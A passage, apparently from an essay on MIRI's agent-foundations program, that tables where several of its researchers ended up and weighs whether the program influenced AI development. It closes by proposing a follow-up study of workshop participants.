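| Paul Christiano | Probabilistic truth, reflective oracles | Training language models on human feedback at OpenAI; head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from 2024 |
| Jan Leike | The grain of truth solution | Alignment research at DeepMind and OpenAI, where Leike co-led the Superalignment team until 2024 |
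| Nate Soares | Tiling, the 2014 agenda | Public advocacy as MIRI's president |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Logical uncertainty, infra-Bayesianism | Learning theory for aligned AI at CORAL |
| Abram Demski | Embedded agency, logical uncertainty | Independent research on tiling and trust |

Christiano and Leike had the most influence on how companies train AI, after they moved to machine learning. Their work on self-reference may have taught them to think clearly about advanced AI, or they may have been able people who would have done well anywhere. Leike was studying ideal agents under Hutter before he worked with MIRI's researchers. It is also unclear whether their influence was good by the program's own standards, since Ngo argues that researchers who joined AI companies out of concern for safety sped up the development they were worried about.

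A fairer test would be to follow everyone who attended the workshops, MIRIx groups and summer programs, and compare them with similar applicants who didn't attend. MIRI has lists of participants for some of its workshops, but nobody seems to have done this kind of follow-up.
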